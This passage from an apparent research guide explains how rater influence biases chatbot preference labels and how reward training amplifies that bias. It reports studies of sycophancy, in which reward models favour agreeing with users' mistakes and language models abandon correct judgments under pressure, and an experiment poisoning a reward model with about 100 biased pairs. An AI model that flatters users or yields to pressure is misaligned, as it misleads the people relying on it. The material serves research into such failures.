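Some raters may respond to what they think the organiser wants. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) estimates how much this could matter by openly asking participants for particular answers. The researchers tell one group that they expect people with these instructions to give high answers, and another group that they expect low ones. According to the World Bank's *more experimenter demand effects*, this wording avoids a lie because the researchers do expect the two groups to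 respond that way. In a stronger version, they ask participants to do them a favour by answering higher or lower than they normally would.

Suppose raters give a new chatbot an average of 5.3 when the organiser asks for high scores and 4.8 when asked for low ones. If their usual wish to please affects scores no more than these requests do, and the requests shift scores in the intended direction, the average they would give without that wish lies between 4.8 and 5.3. For last year's chatbot, the interval might be 4.5 to 4.9, which overlaps the first.

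In the worst case, raters who want to please the company favour the new model and mark down the old one. The new model's real lead could then be anywhere from

4.8 − 4.9 = −0.1 to 5.3 − 4.5 = 0.8

so an observed lead of 0.4 might come entirely from the wish to please. If raters want to please the company by praising both chatbots, the wish adds to both averages and mostly cancels. Comparing the two low scores and then the two high scores gives a lead of 0.3 to 0.4. The worst case applies when raters know which model is new, which is another reason to hide the names.

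de Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 classic economics tasks in seven experiments with about 19,000 participants. The intervals from the weaker requests averaged 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The stronger requests had an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. If chatbot scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, these figures correspond to about 0.16 and 0.72 points. The participants made choices in games and didn't rate texts, so this is only a rough guide for rating projects. An *Online Appendix* to the study provides software that calculates confidence intervals for the bounds.

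A wide interval can cause a false alarm, because it shows that raters would give different scores if someone asked them to, even if nobody has. A narrow interval can be falsely reassuring. A contractor who fears losing work may feel more pressure every day than one sentence in an experiment can create, and the true average could then lie outside the interval.

### Looking for influence in existing data

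Often nobody suspects a problem until the project has ended. Its records may still contain useful comparisons, but without random assignment the organiser needs to check each one for explanations other than social or organisational influence.

| Method | Data it needs | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Split the variance by answer, rater and team | Several teams that scored the same answers | Team members already had different tastes when they joined |
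| Many-facet Rasch model | Enough shared answers to connect all the raters | A sincere difference in taste looks like severity |
| Compare each score with the one visible before it | The order of the ratings and what each screen showed | Everyone gives a good answer a high score |
| Look for a change when the guidance changed | Dates, versions and some answers rated on both sides | Something else changed at the same time |
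| Compare with held-out raters | New ratings of the same answers | The new raters have different tastes or less skill |

#### Differences between raters and teams

A score can be divided into parts:

score = overall average + answer + rater + team + remainder

For example, two teams might score the same 200 chatbot answers. The two raters in the first team average 5.1 and 4.9, and those in the second average 4.1 and 3.9. Raters differ by 0.2 points within each team, but the teams differ by a full point, so something team members share probably matters more than their individual habits. Statisticians use mixed-effects models to separate team differences from individual ones across many raters, and to allow for people who have rated only a few answers.

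A rule that affects few answers can barely change a team's average. The team in the opening table takes 2 points off every polite answer, but if only one answer in ten is polite, its average falls by 0.2. So the organiser should also check whether the gap between teams depends on the type of answer. Neither comparison will reveal an influence that reaches every team.

Thomas and colleagues fitted mixed-effects models to labels for Microsoft's Bing search engine and found that individual labellers' baseline scores ranged from 7 to 79 on a 100-point scale. The hour of the day mattered much less, moving average scores from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 above it. But individual differences partly cancel when each item goes to several randomly chosen people, while a night shift could lower every score collected in those hours. The labellers had trained with long guidelines, passed a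 test and worked under regular audits, so the effects weren't limited to careless beginners. They judged web pages, though, and the effects may differ in size for chatbot answers.

A few people can also dominate the data because they label most of the items. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, propose dividing each person's vote by the probability that they answer a given item. If two raters who each answer half of all items vote for A, each vote counts as 2. If one rater who answers a tenth of them votes for B, that vote counts as 10, so B wins. In two of the four datasets they examined, people who had labelled more items tended to be less accurate. With only two labels per item, the method raised the accuracy of majority votes from 77 to 81% in one of these datasets and from 79 to about 82% in the other. But in their simulations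 it made results worse when the busiest people were the most accurate. They note that organisers usually can't tell which situation applies without knowing the true labels, so it isn't safe to apply this correction automatically to preference data.

#### Separating harsh raters from bad answers

A rater with a low average may be harsh or may have received bad answers. Many-facet Rasch models, which researchers often use to study essay marking, estimate both at once:

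ln(P(k) ÷ P(k − 1)) = quality of the answer − severity of the rater − difficulty of step k

Here P(k) is the probability of a score of k, and the last term is the difficulty of getting k instead of the score below it. Suppose an answer's quality is 1.5 and the step from 4 to 5 has a difficulty of 0.5. For a rater with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5, so if the rater gives either a 4 or a 5, the chance of a 5 is 62%. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, that chance is 82%.

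The raters don't all need to score the same answers. If Ana and Ben share some answers, and Ben and Chloe share others, the organiser can use the statistical model to compare Ana with Chloe. The organiser can also add a term for the team to the model, or estimate each rater's severity before and after a calibration session.

A statistical model of rater severity measures each rater only relative to the others, usually with the average set to zero. If a new rule makes all raters harsher by the same amount, the model's estimates of the chatbot's answer quality will fall even if the answers haven't changed. The model can also flag raters whose scores are unusually predictable. They may be copying a colleague or keeping to the middle of the scale for safety, but a very careful rater could produce the same pattern.

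#### Following the previous score

If raters could see a colleague's score, the organiser can check whether their own scores moved towards it. A correlation between earlier and later scores proves little, because good answers get high scores even from raters who haven't seen each other's scores. Comparing raters who saw different scores for the same answer gives better evidence. If the tool hid some of the earlier scores, the organiser can also check whether later scores match the visible ones more closely than the hidden ones.

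People are also influenced by their own earlier scores. Thomas and colleagues examined more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 people. When a person's first label in a working session was "bad", their later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". When the first label was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect". Researchers who test for copying without accounting for each rater's own previous scores might mistake this habit for copying others.

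A rater who gives high scores throughout could produce some of the same pattern, but then the fiftieth label would match the first as often as the second did. Thomas and colleagues found that the second label was the most likely to match, and that the effect disappeared soon after the tenth. This makes it much more likely that the first label influenced the ones that followed.

In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021) used a simpler test. They asked 109 crowd workers what position search results took on questions such as whether zoos should exist. Workers' first labels had a correlation of 0.31 with the average of their other labels, and the paper treated this as evidence of anchoring. However, workers who tended to read every page as supportive would produce the same correlation, and so would topics on which most pages really were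 supportive.

When the researchers chose clearer search results and recruited workers with better records, the correlation fell to 0.04 and a chance-corrected measure of agreement rose from 0.21 to 0.79. They also changed the topics and the countries they recruited from, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

#### A change of rules, or a holiday

Suppose an employer tells raters on 1 March to penalise emojis. The average score for chatbot answers with emojis falls from 4.8 to 4.1, while the average for answers without them falls from 4.9 to 4.8. The second change suggests that about 0.1 of the drop has nothing to do with the rule. The estimated effect is therefore

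(4.1 − 4.8) − (4.8 − 4.9) = −0.6

Google could examine its December 2024 change to the skipping rule in the same way, by comparing scores for coding and mathematics prompts with scores for everyday prompts.

The organiser should choose the date before looking at the scores. Someone who tests each of 100 days for a sudden change, with a 5% risk of error each time, can expect about five false alarms.

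Thomas and colleagues describe one such alarm that looked convincing. In April 2021, a quality score for part of Bing fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight, when its normal daily variation was about 0.1. Nobody had changed the rating system, and the team knew of no change to the search engine that could explain the drop. Most of it came from raters in a few countries, and the score returned to normal when the team collected new labels. A major religious festival, which many people in most of those countries observed, had begun around the time of the drop. Thomas and colleagues suspect that tiredness or hunger affected the ratings, but they didn't interview the raters and can't be sure.

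If Microsoft had revised its guidelines that week, the revision would have seemed the obvious cause. Having raters rescore some old answers after a change helps separate the effect of new standards from that of new answers, but it wouldn't remove the effect of a festival. To account for that, the organiser also needs raters who work on the same days under the old rules. Thomas and colleagues recommend releasing work on all the systems being compared at the same time, so that a bad week affects them equally.

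#### Raters from outside

All the methods above except the date test can miss an influence that affects every rater, and the date test needs a known starting point. Held-out raters, who have never seen the rule or spoken to the team, give scores to compare with the team's. In the opening example, they would score the polite answers about 2 points higher than the team did and the brisk answers about the same. A gap only on the polite answers would point to a rule about politeness more clearly than a general difference in severity would.

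New raters may also disagree with the team because they have less experience or want different things from a chatbot. The organiser can reduce these differences by hiring everyone from the same pool and randomly choosing who stays outside the team.

Where no fact settles the matter, the organiser still has to decide whose taste the project is supposed to measure.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

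Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before combining people's preferences, developers should check whether the ratings reflect real preferences. They propose four tests of consistency.

| Test | What the rater sees | What inconsistent answers may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The same item at another time | The rater has no real opinion about it |
| Framing | The same question or request in different words | The rater forms an opinion on the spot from the wording |
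| Order | The same two answers in reverse order | The rater favours a position or isn't reading carefully |
| Cross-item | Several items about the same value | The rater has no settled position on it |

For the first three tests, the score is the share of pairs on which a rater gives the same response. Ghafouri and colleagues count scores within about 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale as the same. The cross-item test uses the correlation between a rater's answers to related items.

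They applied the temporal test to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, and the framing test to PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful users' requests were. They didn't run the other two tests on either dataset.

#### PRISM

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54.

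Of the 44 cases, 25 were classified as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion, and 14 as "constructed preferences", meaning opinions formed on the spot. The Kanye West case is in the second group because a neutral answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases were attributed to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

These proportions describe only the cases the researchers had selected for inconsistency, so they don't show that 57% of PRISM ratings are meaningless. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving generic remarks were classified as non-attitudes. A rater might have wanted a warmer greeting that day, although this hardly explains a change from 10 to 100.

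It is also unclear how common such inconsistency is. One of the study's tables gives a rate of 20% for 683 similar pairs in PRISM, and another gives 55% for 43,933 pairs. Both figures suggest a serious problem, but a developer deciding how many ratings to discard would need to know which is closer to the true rate.

#### PluriHarms

The framing test used seven pairs of similar requests and 100 raters. The researchers judged the requests in three of the pairs to be equivalent. Raters' scores for the two requests in these pairs differed by no more than 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

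Comparing the average scores within each pair helps separate random error from shared bias. Two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, so these differences largely cancelled out. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so their wording seems to have shifted many raters' scores in the same direction. However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters might reasonably have thought that "ignoring alarms" made the first version worse.

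The 18.6% of harm verdicts that flipped and the 13.2-point difference mentioned earlier both come from the PluriHarms dataset. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced it, notes that the raters were all based in the United States and judged prompts in English, not model responses. The results therefore apply to ratings of chatbot answers by analogy, while the PRISM findings apply directly.

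For these results, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme ÷ variance expected in random groups of the same person's scores

Ghafouri and colleagues divide the variance of a person's scores for one kind of request by the variance of random sets of that person's scores, and treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. For example, if the scores for privacy requests have a variance of 300 and the random sets have a variance of 600, the ratio is 0.5.

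In the study's analysis, the more consistent half of raters scored requests 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. The abstract describes this gap as the shift from filtering out inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points if both halves rated equal numbers of requests.

To study how filtering raters affects majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted it as harmful if most scored it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. They don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They also don't report how many verdicts would change between two random draws from the same raters, which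 would show how many of the changes were due to chance.

The gap between the two halves is too large to be chance, but the inconsistency ratio behind it is flawed because a theme can contain both mild and extreme requests. A rater who gives low scores to most of them and high scores only to the worst will have a high variance within the theme and may look inconsistent without having changed their mind, while one who scores nearly everything as very harmful will look stable. This could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or weighting ratings this way produces a better reward model.

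#### Consistent raters can share a bias

Tiredness, ambiguous wording, careless reading or a real change of mind can all make a rater inconsistent, so inconsistency isn't itself evidence of social influence. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, and that it varied more between themes than between people. An organiser might therefore do better to rewrite the questions on a difficult theme than to look for bad raters.

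A more serious problem for detecting influence is that raters who always obey an instruction will pass the tests. The team in the opening example could give the same polite answer a 3 on ten different days. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about someone who always interprets "helpful" as "informative".

Filtering out inconsistent raters could even strengthen a shared bias. Suppose four of ten raters always follow a team lead's rule against politeness, and the other six give their own opinions less consistently. If the organiser removes the three least consistent raters, all from the second group, the rule's followers go from 40% of the raters to 57% and win a majority vote.

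To find such a rule, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria. They also suggest a differential item functioning analysis, which checks whether groups that otherwise judge alike differ on particular items. It would identify, for example, two teams that agree about brisk answers but disagree about polite ones.

### What a dataset should record

Few of these checks are possible if the dataset contains only the final labels. Draws and colleagues offer a 12-question checklist for anyone planning a crowdsourcing task or documenting a finished one. They adapted it from a list that Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony wrote for business decisions.

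Several questions concern the influences discussed here: whether the task gives workers "some notion of other people's evaluation" of an item, whether workers have a financial or social reason to favour certain answers, whether they might focus too much on one reference point, and whether irrelevant information could sway them. The remaining questions cover liking for an item, information that stands out, preconceptions, stereotypes, unclear task length, overconfidence, unforeseen consequences for the worker and fear of not getting paid.

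Draws and colleagues applied the checklist to 27 crowdsourcing papers from 2018 to 2020. They couldn't rule out anchoring in 81% of the papers or groupthink in 15%, and only eight discussed any such bias. These figures show where a bias was possible, not how often it occurred. The groupthink figure may be too low for rating projects, because the groupthink question is about task design, and a task description wouldn't normally mention a private chat group. The checklist also has no separate question about revised guidelines, team leads or where people work.

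A rating project could add these to its records:

| What to record | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Everything on the screen, including other people's scores and AI suggestions | Whether raters followed what they saw |
| The first score and every revision, with the reason for the change | Weight on advice and the effect of discussion |
| The order of the items and the rater's local time | Influence from earlier scores, and tiredness |
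| Codes for the rater, team, lead, reviewer and workplace | Differences between people and between groups |
| The guidance, briefing and question in use that day | The effect of a new rule or a change of wording |
| Pay rules, agreement thresholds and reasons for removing raters | Whether selection or incentives produced the agreement |

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a study of how prompt wording affects language models, contains a useful example of such records. Three undergraduates checked whether model answers were correct. The study includes their instructions and pay, and states that they knew their work would appear in a research paper but not what the paper was about. It also reports a total of 10,800 labels and about six hours of work per student, or about six seconds per label. That may be enough time to compare a short answer with the correct one, but it would be a warning sign if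 the students had been judging long explanations.

Records are also useful when the organiser decides not to remove an influence. Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2021) argue in *Managing Bias in Human-Annotated Data* that organisers should measure biases, store the results with the data and let users choose whether to adjust for them. For example, a company that wants a less effusive chatbot could use labels from raters who were told to penalise flattery, while a researcher studying public taste could leave those labels out. This works only if the dataset identifies which raters had that instruction.

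Detailed records can themselves put pressure on raters. A manager who can see which raters disagreed with the team lead might hold it against them, so the project should replace names with codes and keep the list matching codes to names away from anyone who decides on pay or contracts.

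## How a shared influence reaches the trained model

If nobody detects an influence on the raters, the developer trains the reward model on their uncorrected labels, and the model learns the effect of the influence along with the raters' own judgments.

### From labels to rewards

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It has the same form as the one for the grid game described earlier, with rewards in place of points:

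P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Equal rewards give A a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives it 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. For a single pair with many labels, the best fit is

reward of A − reward of B = ln(share choosing A ÷ share choosing B)

Suppose raters have learned from their employer to treat politeness as flattery. This adds a constant b to the brisk answer's lead:

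P(brisk preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(difference in reward + b)))

If a brisk and a polite answer are equally useful and b is 0.4, about 60% of labels will favour the brisk one. The reward model then learns to score the brisk answer about 0.4 higher. The labels would look the same if the brisk answer really were that much better, so the model can't distinguish the bias from a difference in quality.

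More labels don't help. With 100 independent labels, the margin of error around the 60% is about 10 points, so the true 50% is still barely possible. With 10,000 labels the margin is 1 point, which excludes the true 50%, and the developer can be almost certain of a wrong figure.

A bias reaches the reward model in this way only if it correlates with a feature of the answer, such as its tone or length. If software shuffles the order of the answers, a habit of favouring the first one only adds noise.

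### Correlated raters and a persistent shift

Raters who share an influence also make similar errors, which reduces how much each new rating adds. The effective sample size is the number of independent ratings that would carry as much information:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of ratings and r is the correlation between any two raters. With 1,000 ratings and an r of only 0.05, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 50.95, or about 20. The margin of error around a 60% share grows from 3 points to about 22. Another 9,000 ratings from the same group would leave the effective sample size at about 20, because it cannot exceed 1 ÷ r.

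The formula assumes that every rater's errors are correlated with every other rater's. If the 1,000 raters work in 50 teams of 20 and their errors are correlated only within teams, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the effective sample size is 513. Many small teams can therefore provide far more information than one large team.

Correlation costs precision, while a persistent shift moves the answer itself. Either can occur without the other.

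| Influence | Effect on the ratings | What more ratings do |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 50 team leads teaches a different taste | Raters in a team err together, but the teams err in different directions | Help if they come from new teams |
| One rule against politeness reaches every team | All teams err in the same direction, even if each rater works alone | Make the wrong average more certain |

Whether an influence counts as correlation or as a shift can depend on the project's size. One team lead's taste adds a small error to a project with 50 teams, but it biases every label when that lead's team is the only one.

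### A hypothesis about raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this distinction to raters' working conditions. They propose that stressful or distressing work changes a rater's mood, attention and ability to regulate emotion, and that these changes affect which answers the rater prefers. The distress could carry over from safety work, in which people label violent or abusive material, or come from the preference task itself when prompts concern abuse or self-harm.

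They guess that strained raters favour answers that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally, and delay practical advice. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting answer. That answer's overall share of choices rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53%, and the learned reward gap is ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47), or 0.12.

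The 80% of labels from other raters dilute the distressed raters' effect from 15 points to 3, but a dataset ten times larger with the same mix of raters would still have the 3-point shift. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200. Raising the correlation within groups from 0 to 0.2 cuts the effective sample size from 1,000 to 25 but leaves the shift at 3 points.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

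| Prediction | What a test would need |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer unconditional comfort more as their exposure to distressing content grows | Companies' records of individual raters |
| A model's comforting style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | Answers from public models |
| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on distressing prompts | Models with known differences in rating conditions |
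| Affected models comfort users more, relative to how often they redirect them to practical help | The same |
| On borderline prompts, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support instead of a standard refusal | The same |

The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers per prompt. Software would then measure features such as how early the first comforting sentence appears and how often the answer uses clinical language. The planned pilot compares three versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, from successive stages of training. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons for Tulu's preference training, so the pilot can test the measuring method but not the effect of strain on human raters.

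This is a hypothesis without any data on raters. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters. Even a clear result from the audit would have another plausible explanation, since a company may tell raters to reward comforting replies to distressed users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept this possibility and acknowledge that only rater records or controlled experiments could identify the cause. The first prediction is therefore the most important. A company could test it by randomising when distressing prompts appear in normal work and checking whether raters' next choices change.

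### How training enlarges a small preference

Developers train a chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty of strength λ for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If training reaches the ideal balance between reward and penalty, a reward gap of g between two answers multiplies the odds of the favoured one by e^(g ÷ λ).

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of λ as between 0.01 and 0.1. The table assumes a choice between two answers that the starting model gives equally often.

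| Labels that favour the answer | Reward gap | Share of outputs if λ = 1 | Share of outputs if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 53% | 77% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 99.9999% |

So a bias that moves 10% of labels could decide nearly all of the chatbot's answers. Real training usually falls short of the ideal balance and involves far more than two possible answers, so the table shows a tendency rather than a forecast. The 2024 paper *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* described an extreme form of this tendency, "preference collapse", in which the trained model discards minority preferences altogether, and reported it in experiments with two language models.

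Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, so that developers can control how varied the outputs are. At one setting, the outputs match the proportions in the labels, apart from any bias in the starting model. That would stop a 60% share of the labels from becoming 98% of the outputs, but it wouldn't restore the correct 50%. They also found that output quality fell when diversity was very high. If the minority labels are mistakes, favouring the majority improves the outputs.

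#### Agreement with false beliefs

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this process affects chatbots' tendency to agree with users' mistakes. They divide the possible answers to a prompt into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that correct it. Training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards. When the training pressure is weak, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

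How common a favoured behaviour becomes also depends on how often the starting model produces it. Suppose every agreeing answer receives a reward 0.4 higher than every correction, and λ is 0.1. A model that starts out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing 98% of the time. One that starts at 1% would reach 36%, but one that starts at 0.01% would reach only about 0.5%.

Most raters can favour agreement in most pairs without creating the bias. Suppose 55% of raters favour the agreeing answer in nine pairs, but only 5% do in a tenth pair, where agreement would be dangerous. Each of the nine pairs contributes ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) = 0.20 to the reward gap and the tenth contributes −2.94, so the average is −0.11 and the reward model would score correction higher overall.

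Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreeing with a user who suggests or defends a wrong answer to a factual question. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more candidates increased agreement on the prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the others.

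This is good evidence that optimisation pushes a chatbot towards answers the reward model scores highly. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the experiment started with finished reward models. Some of those models may have scored wrong answers highly because they lacked the relevant facts, rather than because raters had rewarded agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may choose the answer that seems more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. If so, having someone else label them would help, but they haven't tested this. They also derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the example above, it would subtract 0.4 from the reward of every agreeing answer. A developer who wanted to do the same for a politeness rule would first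 need to know that the rule had biased the labels, and have a reliable way to detect politeness.

#### A small number of consistent labels

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how many biased labels it takes to teach a reward model a bias in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took a preference dataset, removed every example containing a list, and then added pairs of answers that differed only in whether they used a list, always marking the answer with the list as better.

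Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (no more than about 100 pairs), and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. When the researchers used biased reward models to train a chatbot, the chatbot produced lists and bold text more often than before.

The experimenters created these pairs, and GPT-4 had labelled the original dataset, so the study doesn't measure human influence. The experimenters also removed all other lists, so no label contradicted the new ones. In a real project, labels from raters unaware of a rule favouring lists would provide contrary evidence. The chatbot also used more lists and bold text after training with the reward model trained without the added pairs, so the added bias wasn't the only cause.

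### Would raters notice a wrong label?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether developers can catch bad labels by asking raters to explain them. It used a method from psychology called choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what someone chose and checks whether they notice.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some choices, a new page showed one answer, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants reported only 18 of these 200 swaps (9%). One person had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the person praised its "specific and accurate information".

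The 91% doesn't mean that participants accepted the new answer that often. AI models sorted the written reasons, with some human checking:

| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said the answer was not the one they chose | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Gave only vague reasons | 35.5% |

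Only the third group clearly adopted the swapped answer. People in the second group may have remembered their real choice without rereading the page, or noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine people never objected during the task but described the manipulation afterwards. Wu argues that the reason someone didn't object makes no difference to a company, since a wrong label stays in the dataset unless someone objects.

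That is true of labels that are already wrong. Ordinary rating tools don't swap people's choices, so the study doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are unreliable. It does show that a plausible written reason is weak evidence that the label records what the rater preferred. A rater who has adopted a team lead's verdict could probably justify it just as fluently. Raters who can still see both answers might notice more swaps than the participants, who saw only one when they wrote their reasons.

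Using AI judges may not solve the problem, because models that can identify their earlier choice may still abandon it under pressure. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, and nine of them almost always flagged the error. But when Wu reported their choice correctly and said the other answer was much better, the typical model switched to it 91% of the time.

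### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu also tested how much damage wrong labels do. He took about 160,000 pairs of chatbot answers that crowd workers had labelled for Anthropic, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained reward models on the result. He measured accuracy as how often a model gave the higher reward to the answer people had chosen in a separate test set. He also measured the average reward margin between the two answers.

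| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy for the smaller model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

The margin fell much faster than accuracy. A model with 86 million parameters lost half its margin when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and one with 2 billion lost half when 32.6% were wrong. Wu concludes that accuracy, the usual check, can miss serious damage.

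The Bradley-Terry formula accounts for part of the smaller margin. If 80% of raters prefer an answer and someone reverses a random fifth of the labels, the share of labels favouring that answer falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but the same answer still gets the higher reward. A halved margin therefore doesn't mean that half the comparisons are wrong.

Another test by Wu shows that the damage went beyond this shrinkage. He used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers, then scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The improvement from picking shrank as more labels were wrong, and disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores for their picks kept rising with the number of candidates, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. Even random scores would rise this way, because the highest of 64 numbers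 tends to be higher than the highest of two. Since the scoring model learned from the original labels, the test can't detect a bias already in them.

Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more harm than reversing those on the clearest 30%. Social influence probably also has the most effect on close pairs, so this is the most relevant of Wu's experiments. But the experiment reversed every label in the chosen group, whichever answer had won. Raters who dislike politeness would change only the labels that favoured a polite answer, so the reward model would learn a consistent preference against politeness.

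### When a large dataset helps

Large datasets and robust reward models remove the effect of random errors, as a comparison with the earlier shift of 0.4 shows, but they don't necessarily remove the effect of an influence that raters share.

| Share who would prefer the brisk answer without any influence | After 20% random reversals | After a shared shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% | 27% |
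| 45% | 47% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 68% | 86% |

Random reversals move every share towards 50% but never change which answer wins, so enough labels will still reveal the winner. The shared shift does change the winner when the two answers are close, though it does less harm when one is clearly better. As chatbots improve and their answers become harder to tell apart, a bias of the same size could decide more comparisons.

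Experiments with random errors support the reassuring view. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated noise that altered 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Results followed the same overall trend as with clean labels, though the researchers suspect that noisy labels require more data. Random errors can still be too common for training to work. *PaTaRM* (2025) found that a standard reward model performed no better than chance once half the labels were randomly reversed, as expected, since such labels contain no information.

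Methods designed for noisy labels often assume the same kind of error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one called robust DPO, which assumes that every label has the same known chance ε of being reversed. For a single pair, its correction amounts to

corrected share = (observed share − ε) ÷ (1 − 2ε)

If a shared bias produced the 60% and the developer sets ε to 0.1, the corrected share is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. The correction moves the estimate further from the true 50% because it treats the minority labels as mistakes. Filtering out inconsistent raters or paying raters to agree can have the same effect.

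A shared influence may do little harm, however, if it only changes how raters use the scale. A team that writes "much better" where another writes "slightly better", as the two vendors for the NVIDIA dataset may have done, can still choose the same winner. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which studies labels with several grades of preference, a systematic shift in calibration left average accuracy between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 without it. Making half the labels random lowered accuracy to 0.757. This result does not show that a bias favouring one style of answer would be similarly harmless.

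Accuracy can also be misleading if the test labels come from the same raters. When two answers are equally useful, a reward model that always prefers the brisk one would match 60% of the biased test labels, while a model with no preference would match 50%, so the developer would keep the biased model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out this problem for strained raters, and it applies equally to raters who share a rule or a team lead. Test labels from people outside the group would remove the biased model's advantage, unless those people had learned the same rule elsewhere.
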